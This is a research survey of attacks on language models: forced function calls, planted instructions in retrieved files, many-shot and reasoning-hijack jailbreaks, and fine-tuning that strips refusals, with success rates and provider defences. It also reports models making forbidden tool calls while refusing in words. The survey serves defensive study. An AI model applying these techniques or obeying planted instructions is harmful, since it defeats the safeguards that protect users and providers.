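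In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building applications on GPT-4, soon after its release. They built an assistant for a fictional food delivery company. It disclosed the full technical description of its functions when asked, called them with whatever inputs the user supplied, and helped to attack the company's software through one of them. The paper demonstrates these attacks but reports no success rates. The attacks target the company that built the assistant, which is a different problem from a user seeking dangerous information.

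Pelrine and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 would give harmful answers if the instructions came from a function or a document instead of the user, but the attack failed. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, succeeded by targeting the arguments a model writes when it calls a function, instead of its final reply. They put the harmful request in a function's description and used an API setting that forced the model to call that function. The model could not skip the call and reply with a refusal, and it wrote the harmful text in the argument.

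The researchers tried each of 50 requests up to five times, with GPT-4 as the judge. For three of the six models, they also sent the same text as an ordinary chat message, and then made the function call optional.

| Model | ASR, forced call | ASR, optional call | ASR, same text in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

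The other three models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B, all reached 100% with a forced call.

The wording stayed the same in all three columns, so most of the difference must come from the interface. On GPT-4o, the attack depended almost entirely on forcing the function call. Forcing the call resembles prefilling, since both remove the point at which the model would normally refuse. On Claude and Gemini, about a third of requests still succeeded when the model was free to decline, which suggests that their training also protected function arguments less well than chat replies. Gemini's content filter had blocked about a third of the requests in two other attacks but had no effect here.

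The models could still recognise the harm when prompted to look for it. Adding a one-sentence instruction to the function's description, telling the model to check that the function was safe, cut the attack success rate to 10% on GPT-4 and to zero on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini. When the same sentence was placed at the end of the user's message, the attack still succeeded 50% of the time on GPT-4o. But an attacker using the API writes both the function description and the user message, so the provider would have to add the instruction itself. Wu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to overcome it.

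### Refusing in words and acting anyway

More recent studies have found a related gap between what models write and what they do, though they have not tested Wu and colleagues' attack on current models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with simulated tools for work in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Each model sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message.

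With explicit safety instructions in the system prompt, there were still 219 such cases, roughly 4% to 5% of the runs with those instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after the tools had returned their data, so a model that opened a patient's file and then declined to share it counted as a case. The potential harm depends on the tool, because refusing after the call may still keep the file from the user but can't reverse an export or a payment.

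Blocking forbidden calls with separate software reduced the amount of private information in the answers of all six models. The models attempted the calls just as often, so the protection came entirely from the software.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap more directly on five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, with and without tools, and calculated

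divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

Dividing by the number of chat refusals keeps a model that rarely refuses from looking worse, or better, for that reason alone.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
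| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to make an unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat. Command R's low figure offers limited reassurance because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

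The matched requests had the same intent, but the tool versions named specific tools, so some of the divergence may come from the wording. False alarms explain little of the divergence, because the rules for spotting unsafe calls flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to the level seen in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. They conclude that the signal explains only part of the gap.

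They may have been measuring the wrong signal in some models. In Qwen3-14B, removing the direction they had identified made the model refuse more. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed a different direction, chosen for its effect on refusals, from the same model, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 11% to 91%. A better-chosen direction might explain more of the gap.

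Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can sometimes also reduce its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with normal answers. In three cases, the models became less willing to make harmful retrieval calls, while their tested behaviour on harmless requests stayed intact. The same training damaged other models. Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run.

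### Instructions inside retrieved documents

With retrieval, a service searches a collection of files and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Pelrine and colleagues planted instructions in a file and asked a GPT-4 assistant to summarise it. The assistant followed them. In one test it described a politician more negatively than the file did, and in another it called a function that transferred money to a bank account. The instructions could be anywhere in the file, as long as the search retrieved that part.

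This kind of attacker may have no access to the model. They only need to place a document where the model will read it while handling an innocent user's request. Because that request is harmless, training the model to refuse harmful requests from users offers little protection. A low attack success rate in chat is therefore weak evidence of safety against this attack. *SoK* adds that a filter on the model's output can't undo an action a tool has already taken.

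Pelrine and colleagues expected many of their attacks to work on later models, but they tested only GPT-4, which they considered the only leading public model with all these features at the time. Neither Cartagena and Teixeira nor Gupta and colleagues repeated the document attack. In both of these later studies, the harmful requests came from the user, so the results don't show whether newer models would obey an instruction planted in a document.

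### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a model could typically take in about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some could take a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Longer inputs enabled attacks that rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without a change to its weights.

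In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, published that year, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a real request at the end. Five dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malicious personality traits, about 128 dialogues were enough to jailbreak Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

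The examples did not have to match the request's subject, as long as they covered a wide enough range of other subjects. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the dangerous material. The basic attack does need API access, because it relies on an invented conversation history.

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a power law. If n is the number of examples,

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K,

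where E is an average over requests, C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how quickly that resistance falls as examples accumulate, and K is what remains however many there are. A lower value on the left means a more likely harmful answer.

This example uses invented figures for a one-word answer, with α = 0.5 and K = 0, and treats the average as if it described a single request. With C = 10 and 16 examples, the right side is 10/√16 = 2.5, so the probability is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

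| Examples in the prompt | Probability of a harmful answer, C = 10 | Probability of a harmful answer, C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| 16 | 8.2% | 0.67% |
| 64 | 29% | 8.2% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% |

With one example in the prompt, doubling C makes the model look more than 20,000 times safer. But an attacker can cancel that improvement by using 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is four times as many here.

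In Anil and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C but left α about the same. Training directly against many-shot prompts of up to ten examples did the same. A test with a short prompt would have shown a large gain in safety, even though a long enough prompt would still work as an attack.

Raising C may be enough if it makes the attack too long to fit in the model's input. However, models have been accepting longer inputs, and combining the examples with another jailbreak reduced the number needed. A lasting fix would have to bring α close to zero or raise K. With K = 5 in the invented example, no number of examples could push the probability above 0.67%. But in-context learning on harmless tasks follows the same kind of law, so a change that stops a model from learning the harmful pattern might also make it worse at learning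 useful ones. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from examples and were more vulnerable.

Changing the prompt before the model sees it worked better. Putting warnings before and after the prompt reduced the success rate of an attack with 205 examples from 61% to 2%, while adding a few demonstrations of refusal reduced it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had put some mitigations in place and was still studying their side effects.

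*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found long-context weaknesses across several model architectures. Neither paper gives C, α or K for the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders would struggle to estimate these values because the calculation needs log-probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. Anil and colleagues excluded Google's models for this reason.

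### Attacks through the model's reasoning

Some developers train reasoning models to think about whether a request is safe before they answer. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imitated the reasoning that such a model displays while working on a problem and put the imitation in the user's message with the harmful request. The model then tended to continue the task and skip its safety check. Unlike placing a prefix in the reasoning stage, this attack requires no control over the model's side of the conversation.

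The researchers used 50 requests for criminal methods, presented as teaching material, and tried each one five or ten times. The table shows how often the models refused or gave only harmless help.

| Model | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.2% | 5.4% |
| o1-pro | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini | 91.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.4% | 0% |

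Kuo and colleagues chose requests that o1 would refuse, which partly explains its high refusal rate before the attack. The drop is still striking, particularly because two other attacks succeeded on o1 only 1% and 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini already refused few requests, so the attack had little room to lower their refusal rates.

A cruder version of the attack failed on o1. When Kuo and colleagues inserted a false statement that the request complied with policy, the model detected the conflict and refused. They suggest that mentioning the policy prompted o1 to check it, while inserting text from partway through a solution did not. This explanation of the two results is plausible, but they offer it as an analogy, not a proof.

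Zhao and colleagues later reran the attack on newer models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 60% of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% against o4-mini and 66% against Grok 3 Mini, but only 11% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The requests and the judge differed from those in the original test, so these rates don't show how much the defences improved. Zhao and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, and may not have tuned the older one as carefully.

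"Chain-of-Thought Hijacking" introduces an attack that gives the model a long, harmless puzzle to reason about before the harmful request. Another model writes the puzzles and revises them after each attempt, based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to what they call refusal dilution. As the harmless reasoning grows, the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what the model attends to, and its internal refusal signal weakens. They measured this in Qwen3-14B by projecting the model's internal activity onto the refusal direction:

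refusal signal = h · v,

where h is the vector of activity at the last token of the input and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The signal fell as the reasoning got longer when the request was harmful, but changed little when it was harmless. In a separate test on the model s1-32B, compliance with harmful requests was 27% when the researchers cut the reasoning short, 51% at its normal length and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

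Reasoning length probably isn't the whole explanation. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of requests at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. With 50 requests per setting, successes ranged only from 34 to 38. Zhao and colleagues point out that the setting may control reasoning length only loosely, but the result gives no sign that asking for more reasoning makes the model either safer or easier to break. These tests also predate the current frontier Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so they show a weakness in the 2025 generation but don't establish how far it persists.

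### What to show users

Displayed reasoning lets users check how a model reached its answer and lets outside testers see whether it identified a danger. It also lets an attacker see which part of a request caused a refusal and copy the model's style of reasoning. Kuo and colleagues found that the DeepSeek-R1 service sometimes displayed a harmful answer before its safety check withdrew it.

Kuo and colleagues recommend hiding reasoning about safety, and note that OpenAI had begun to do this for some dangerous requests in the web version of o3-mini. But the o3-mini API they tested displayed no reasoning, and text imitating o1's reasoning still succeeded against it 98.0% of the time. They write that the attack did somewhat worse on o3-mini than on o1, but their table shows a slightly lower success rate on o1, 94.6%. A company that hides one model's reasoning may gain little if a similar model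 still displays its own.

By 2026, Anthropic's API returned Claude's reasoning only as encrypted "thinking blocks". Developers send these blocks back with later messages so that Claude can keep track of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that the API now also checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are the same as when Claude produced it. If a developer has changed any of these, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

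The rule covers every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. On four of the six models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account.

Anthropic's stated purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model trained on that reasoning could gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

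The change may also make some jailbreaks harder, but Anthropic gives no measurements of this. The attacks by Kuo and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues put their text in the user's message and don't edit earlier reasoning. The change also restricts legitimate developers who shorten old conversations or change tools partway through, though Anthropic offers them other methods. Because of the same restriction, outside testers can no longer change one earlier message, keep Claude's original reasoning, and measure whether the next answer becomes less safe.

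## Fine-tuning through a provider's API

Attacks through tools, long inputs or imitated reasoning leave the model's weights unchanged, but a fine-tuning API lets a customer change them. The provider trains a separate copy of a closed model on the customer's examples and runs that copy for the customer, who never receives the weights. The customer then sends messages and reads replies like any chat user, but the replies come from a model whose weights have changed since the provider trained it to refuse harmful requests.

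Most customers fine-tune a model to get a consistent format, a house style or better results on a specialised task, and a small training file is often enough. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

### From upload to serving

A fine-tuning job has up to four stages, and the provider can place a safeguard at each.

| Stage | What happens | Safeguards that can act |
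|---|---|---|
| Upload | The customer sends a file of example conversations, with the answers the model should learn | The provider screens the file and can reject it |
| Training | The provider adjusts the copy's weights over one or more passes through the file | The provider can mix in refusals of its own, or limit how far training moves the opening tokens |
| Testing | The provider sends harmful requests to the finished model | The provider can withhold a model that answers too many |
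| Serving | The customer uses the new model through the API | Filters, account monitoring and further safety tests |

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes such checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which Microsoft hosts for customers. Before training, Microsoft scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any content exceeds a set severity. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many of the replies are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check.

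A pass covers only those four kinds of content. Microsoft lists no separate category for weapons or cyber misuse, so a pass is weak evidence about the harms that most of the tests in earlier sections measured.

OpenAI put more weight on the serving stage when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that OpenAI continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' models and monitored how customers used them. Neither company gave figures for how often its checks catch a harmful model or stop a harmless one.

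A customer who fine-tunes through an API has much less control over the training than someone who holds the weights. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could choose only the training examples and the number of passes through them.

### Why a few training steps can undo refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, the provider's software adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ_i ln P(a_i | s_i, u_i),

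where s_i is the system prompt in example i, u_i is the user's message and a_i is the answer that the customer wants. L gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to write those answers. The software works in steps, each of which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces L fastest. The number of steps is

steps = examples × epochs / batch size,

where an epoch is one pass through the file and the batch size is the number of examples in each step. Ten examples, five epochs and a batch size of ten make five steps. With that little training on harmful examples, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, got Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer half of their harmful test requests. None of those requests was in the training file.

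Five fine-tuning steps can't teach a model much chemistry, but an attacker only has to reverse the model's refusal training, which leaves most of its knowledge in place.

The reversal may be so quick because of how the effects of training examples add up. Suppose each of ten harmful examples pushes the weights by one unit. Pushes in the same direction add up to ten units, while pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about √10, or 3.2. Ten harmful examples on ten subjects have little in common except that the model complies with the request, so compliance gets a large combined push and anything specific to one subject gets a small one.

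This is a simplification, but it fits later work on shallow safety alignment, also led by Xiangyu Qi, which found that harmful fine-tuning changes a model most at the first few tokens of its answer. It also explains how the damage can spread to requests nothing like the training examples.

The effect of harmless training data needs a different explanation, because the data contains no harmful answers to imitate. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget how to refuse when the new training includes no refusals, or that training it only to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. Pelrine and colleagues cite a third explanation, that fine-tuning forms a thin "wrapper" around a model and leaves most of its internals unchanged. Harmless training would then replace the safety wrapper with a neutral one. The three explanations overlap, and none of the experiments below was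 designed to distinguish between them.

### The experiments of 2023

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, and within months three teams had used OpenAI's fine-tuning APIs to weaken refusals. They showed that little training was needed. Their results are now historical because OpenAI has retired the models and providers have changed their screening.

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

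| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt the same within each pair, so the increase comes from the training.

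Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through the API and weakened the model's refusals nearly as much as fine-tuning on a hundred. The harmless datasets had a much smaller effect, but it means that a company fine-tuning a model to follow instructions better could weaken its refusals without meaning to, and might not notice unless it tested for that. On Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. In both models, the effect varied by type of request, with refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the most weakened.

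GPT-4 was harder to access for fine-tuning because OpenAI had opened it only to selected users. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had access through a testing project with the company, which they describe in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests and answers, then tested it on 59 other requests. One researcher labelled all the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

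The original GPT-4 answered 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version answered 56 (94.9%). The four that the original answered were mild, including tax advice and an article promoting gambling. Because the sample is small, the fine-tuned model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. Zhan and colleagues counted a response as an answer if it helped the user, even if it also tried to dissuade them.

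The paper's better evidence is that GPT-4 scored almost as well on ordinary tests after fine-tuning as before. An uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, had written the training answers. If fine-tuning had replaced GPT-4's knowledge with what was in those answers, its scores should have dropped towards the weaker model's level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 82.0% before and 81.3% after, compared with 69.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest drop on the five tests was three percentage points. The attackers had therefore trained GPT-4 to comply using abilities it already had.

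Fine-tuning did not remove refusal completely. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder requests, and the fine-tuned model answered 10 of them when asked directly. It answered the other six only after several turns of conversation designed to make it more agreeable. The original GPT-4 still refused those six after the same conversation, so getting answers to them required both the fine-tuning and the conversation.

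They put the total cost at under $245. Most of that is an estimate for the labour of writing and checking the examples, which the $0.20 figure for Qi and colleagues' attack leaves out, so the thousandfold difference between the two figures isn't a fair comparison. Comparing the number of examples isn't fair either, because neither 10 nor 340 is a measured minimum and the teams used different data, test requests and judges.

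Pelrine and colleagues, whose work on function calling and document retrieval came up in the last section, also fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They tested the fine-tuned models on 520 harmful requests and used the same kind of GPT-4 judge as Qi and colleagues.

| Training data | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 63.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | Rejected by screening | 91.9% |
| 100 examples with safe answers | 71.2% | 78.5% |
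| 1,000 harmless instructions (Alpaca) | 1.3% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred examples with harmless answers took GPT-4 from almost complete refusal to 71.2%. A thousand harmless instructions from Alpaca had almost no effect, although Qi and colleagues had found that data from the same source considerably weakened refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless data therefore weakens refusal only in some combinations of data and model, and these two studies are not enough to predict which ones.

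GPT-3.5's starting rate of 63.7% is far higher than the 1.8% that Qi and colleagues measured, probably mostly because the tests were worded differently. Pelrine and colleagues ended each request with the first words of a compliant answer, which was apparently enough to get past GPT-3.5's refusals without fine-tuning. GPT-4 refused these requests until they fine-tuned it.

The ending made an even bigger difference to another GPT-4 model, which was fine-tuned in two rounds on harmless text. That model gave harmful answers to 80.8% of requests with the ending and 3.5% without it. Anyone who tested it only with plain requests would have judged it almost as safe as the original.

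Pelrine and colleagues also report that 15 harmful examples were enough to remove "core safeguards", a figure other writers often repeat. It comes from a narrower experiment, in which the researchers trained GPT-4 to spread misinformation about one politician. The experiment shows that a few examples can give GPT-4 a specific bias, but not that 15 examples make it answer harmful requests in general.

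### Adding a jailbreak to the training data

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that by 2025 the attacks by Qi and colleagues and by Pelrine and colleagues no longer worked on commercial APIs. The team, mostly at FAR.AI, wanted to know how much damage fine-tuning could still do, and whether adding a jailbreak prompt would increase it.

The tests covered the strongest models that each company let customers fine-tune. The OpenAI models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and GPT-4. The Google models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, all fine-tuned through Vertex AI. The only Anthropic model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024 that Amazon offered through its Bedrock service. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro went through only some of the tests because of the cost. At the time, OpenAI and Amazon screened training data, but Vertex AI did not.

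The main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three epochs. Murphy and colleagues then sent each model the 60 requests in a short version of StrongREJECT. The design compared four things that an attacker can do:

- use a jailbreak prompt on the original model
- train the model on plain harmful examples and then ask plainly
- train on plain harmful examples and use the jailbreak only when asking
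- put the same jailbreak wording in both the training examples and the final request, which the team calls jailbreak-tuning

They also varied the wording. Some versions used a meaningless trigger or a style instruction unrelated to safety, while others asked for answers in a cipher or a language that is rare in training data. A final type set the model's tendency to be helpful against its refusal training, an approach known as competing objectives.

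| Attack | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Several strong published jailbreak prompts, without training | Below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, below 0.5 on the other models |
| Plain harmful examples | About 0.35 on GPT-4o, with large differences between models |
| Harmful examples with a style instruction | 0.7 or more on GPT-4o |
| Harmful examples with a competing-objectives jailbreak | 0.8 or more |

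Adding a jailbreak to prompts only after plain harmful training achieved part of the effect of using it in both training and prompts. Competing-objectives wording in both came close to the maximum score on several models, including those where plain harmful training had been much less effective. Murphy and colleagues are 95% confident that it was the most effective of their ten attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only that it was among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

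The first row of the table slightly understates what a patient attacker with chat access could do with prompts alone. The team ran each published jailbreak once, although at least one of them depends on sending many variations until something works. However, the fine-tuned models also got only one try.

On GPT-4, the ranking came out differently. The team used less harmful data there than in the main tests, and after three epochs the results were:

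| Wording added to the training examples and the request | Requests refused | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| Meaningless trigger | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| Cipher | 52.9% | 0.20 |
| Competing objectives | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| Neutral style instruction | 39.2% | 0.46 |

With the same amount of harmful data, plain training left GPT-4 refusing nearly everything, while training with a bland style instruction cut its refusal rate to 39.2%. That instruction was also more effective than the competing-objectives wording, both in this test and after four or five epochs. These were partial tests with one version of each kind of wording, so they don't overturn the main result, but they are evidence against treating competing objectives as the strongest choice for every model.

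Models trained with the cipher refused about as often as those trained with competing objectives, but they scored only a little over half as high because their answers were vaguer and less convincing. Murphy and colleagues expect this gap to shrink as models get better at ciphers and rare languages.

Separate tests on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, varied the number of harmful examples from 10 to 100, along with the learning rate and the number of epochs. Every attack had little effect with very light training and reached about the same high score with heavy training. The choice of wording mattered at intermediate amounts of training. A tester who tries only one training recipe could therefore find a large difference between two attacks, or none, depending on how heavy the training is.

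Newer models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding more harmful data raised 1.5 Flash's scores by around 50 percentage points but 2.0 Flash's by only 10 to 20, probably because 2.0 Flash's scores were already close to the maximum.

### What the fine-tuned models could still do

To check whether the attacks had damaged the models, Murphy and colleagues gave four of OpenAI's models 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy after every kind of fine-tuning. The other three scored about the same after jailbreak-tuning as before it, and jailbreak-tuning never did worse than training on plain harmful examples. By contrast, StrongREJECT found that many jailbreak prompts make a model noticeably worse at its task. An attacker who can fine-tune may therefore get both more answers and better ones than an attacker who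 can only chat.

MMLU is only a proxy for the abilities that matter here. It tests exam knowledge, all of which a model could keep while losing the ability to carry out a long, difficult project. StrongREJECT doesn't measure those abilities either, because it doesn't check whether answers are correct. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that once every model scores near the maximum for willingness, the open question is how capable each one is of causing harm, and that nobody can safely publish a test that would fully answer it.

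A fine-tuning job on the closed models cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. GPT-4.1, the model OpenAI had most recently opened to fine-tuning, took the team ten minutes of engineering work. FAR.AI later estimated that finding a universal jailbreak through chat would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two most robust models. These figures come from different years and models, so they don't prove that fine-tuning is generally cheaper, but they suggest that a provider could spend heavily on its chat defences and still be vulnerable to a $50 fine-tuning attack.

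Murphy and colleagues conclude that companies should treat "the release of any fine-tunable model as simultaneously releasing its evil twin". For the models they tested, that fairly describes what fine-tuning can make the weights do. But it overstates what an attacker keeps, because the provider still runs the fine-tuned copy and can delete it or close the account.

### Why strong prompts make strong training attacks

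For each jailbreak, Murphy and colleagues compared its score as a prompt on the original model with its score after jailbreak-tuning. The scores were positively correlated, so jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to produce more harmful models when used in training.

Many of the jailbreaks scored zero as prompts, which could have distorted the result because a jailbreak that nearly worked gets the same zero as a hopeless one. The team removed the zeros and still found much the same trend. However, the comparison included few jailbreaks, and even fewer had much effect as prompts, so the team asks readers to be cautious about the result.

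A hypothetical example shows one way the correlation could arise. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 150. A plain request with a 0.01% chance of success would rise to about 1.5%, and a weak jailbreak with a 1% chance would rise to about 60%. Before fine-tuning, both would probably score zero in a short chat test. If this is roughly what happens, fine-tuning turns a small difference between prompts, which chat testing can't detect, into a large one.

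That explanation must be incomplete, because a meaningless trigger has no effect as a prompt, yet training GPT-4o and GPT-4 on examples containing one made them more harmful than training on plain examples did. On the two small open-weight models, the advantage was inconsistent. Perhaps a model more easily learns an exception for certain words than it learns to stop refusing altogether. Consistent with this, training GPT-4 on examples with jailbreak wording changed its answers to requests without that wording very little. Murphy and colleagues say they have no full explanation.

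If the correlation holds up, developers could rank jailbreaks by their strength as prompts, since running a prompt costs far less than running a training job, and then test the strongest ones in fine-tuning before opening a model to customers. They should still not skip wording that fails as a prompt, given the results with the meaningless triggers.

### What providers block

OpenAI's screening of training data improved during 2023. At first, it flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples in Qi and colleagues' largest attack, although GPT-4 gave every one the highest harmfulness score when asked to judge them. Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack before publishing. By December, Pelrine and colleagues found that the screening blocked both their own openly harmful training sets and the one from Zhan and colleagues' attack. In 2025, Amazon's screening stopped some of Murphy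 and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs on Claude 3 Haiku.

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) shows that harmful training can still get past screening. Even a perfect filter for harmful content would not fully protect a model's refusals, because training on ordinary harmless data sometimes weakens them too.

A provider can also act during training, where the customer has no control. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing examples of refusal into the customer's fine-tuning data.

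| Customer's data | Refusal examples added | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 10 | 72.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% |
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% |

The added refusals helped a lot against harmful data and somewhat against harmless data, but adding more soon stopped helping. The model never returned to its original rate of 1.8% or 5.5%. Qi and colleagues expected this, because OpenAI had created the original refusals with more elaborate training than a few hundred examples could imitate. They did not measure how much the extra data interfered with what the customer wanted the model to learn.

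The most reliable safeguard is not to offer fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini as the models customers can fine-tune, but recommends GPT-5.6 for new work. No GPT-5 or GPT-6 model is on the list. Anthropic was more restrictive in 2025, when Claude 3 Haiku was the strongest Anthropic model that Murphy and colleagues could fine-tune. As a result, all the published attacks through fine-tuning APIs are on models well behind the frontier. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 would still refuse harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, because OpenAI offers no public way to fine-tune it.

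### OpenAI closes its service

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would wind down self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access the same day. On July 2, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost access. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and for o4-mini. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with everything customers built on them. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to separate arrangements. After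 that, nobody will be able to retest any of the models from this section's experiments through OpenAI.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company explained that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting had become cheaper and faster. "We're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning," it wrote. The quoted passages don't mention misuse. Security may have played a part in the decision, but there is no public evidence that it did. The closure removes this attack route regardless of the motive.

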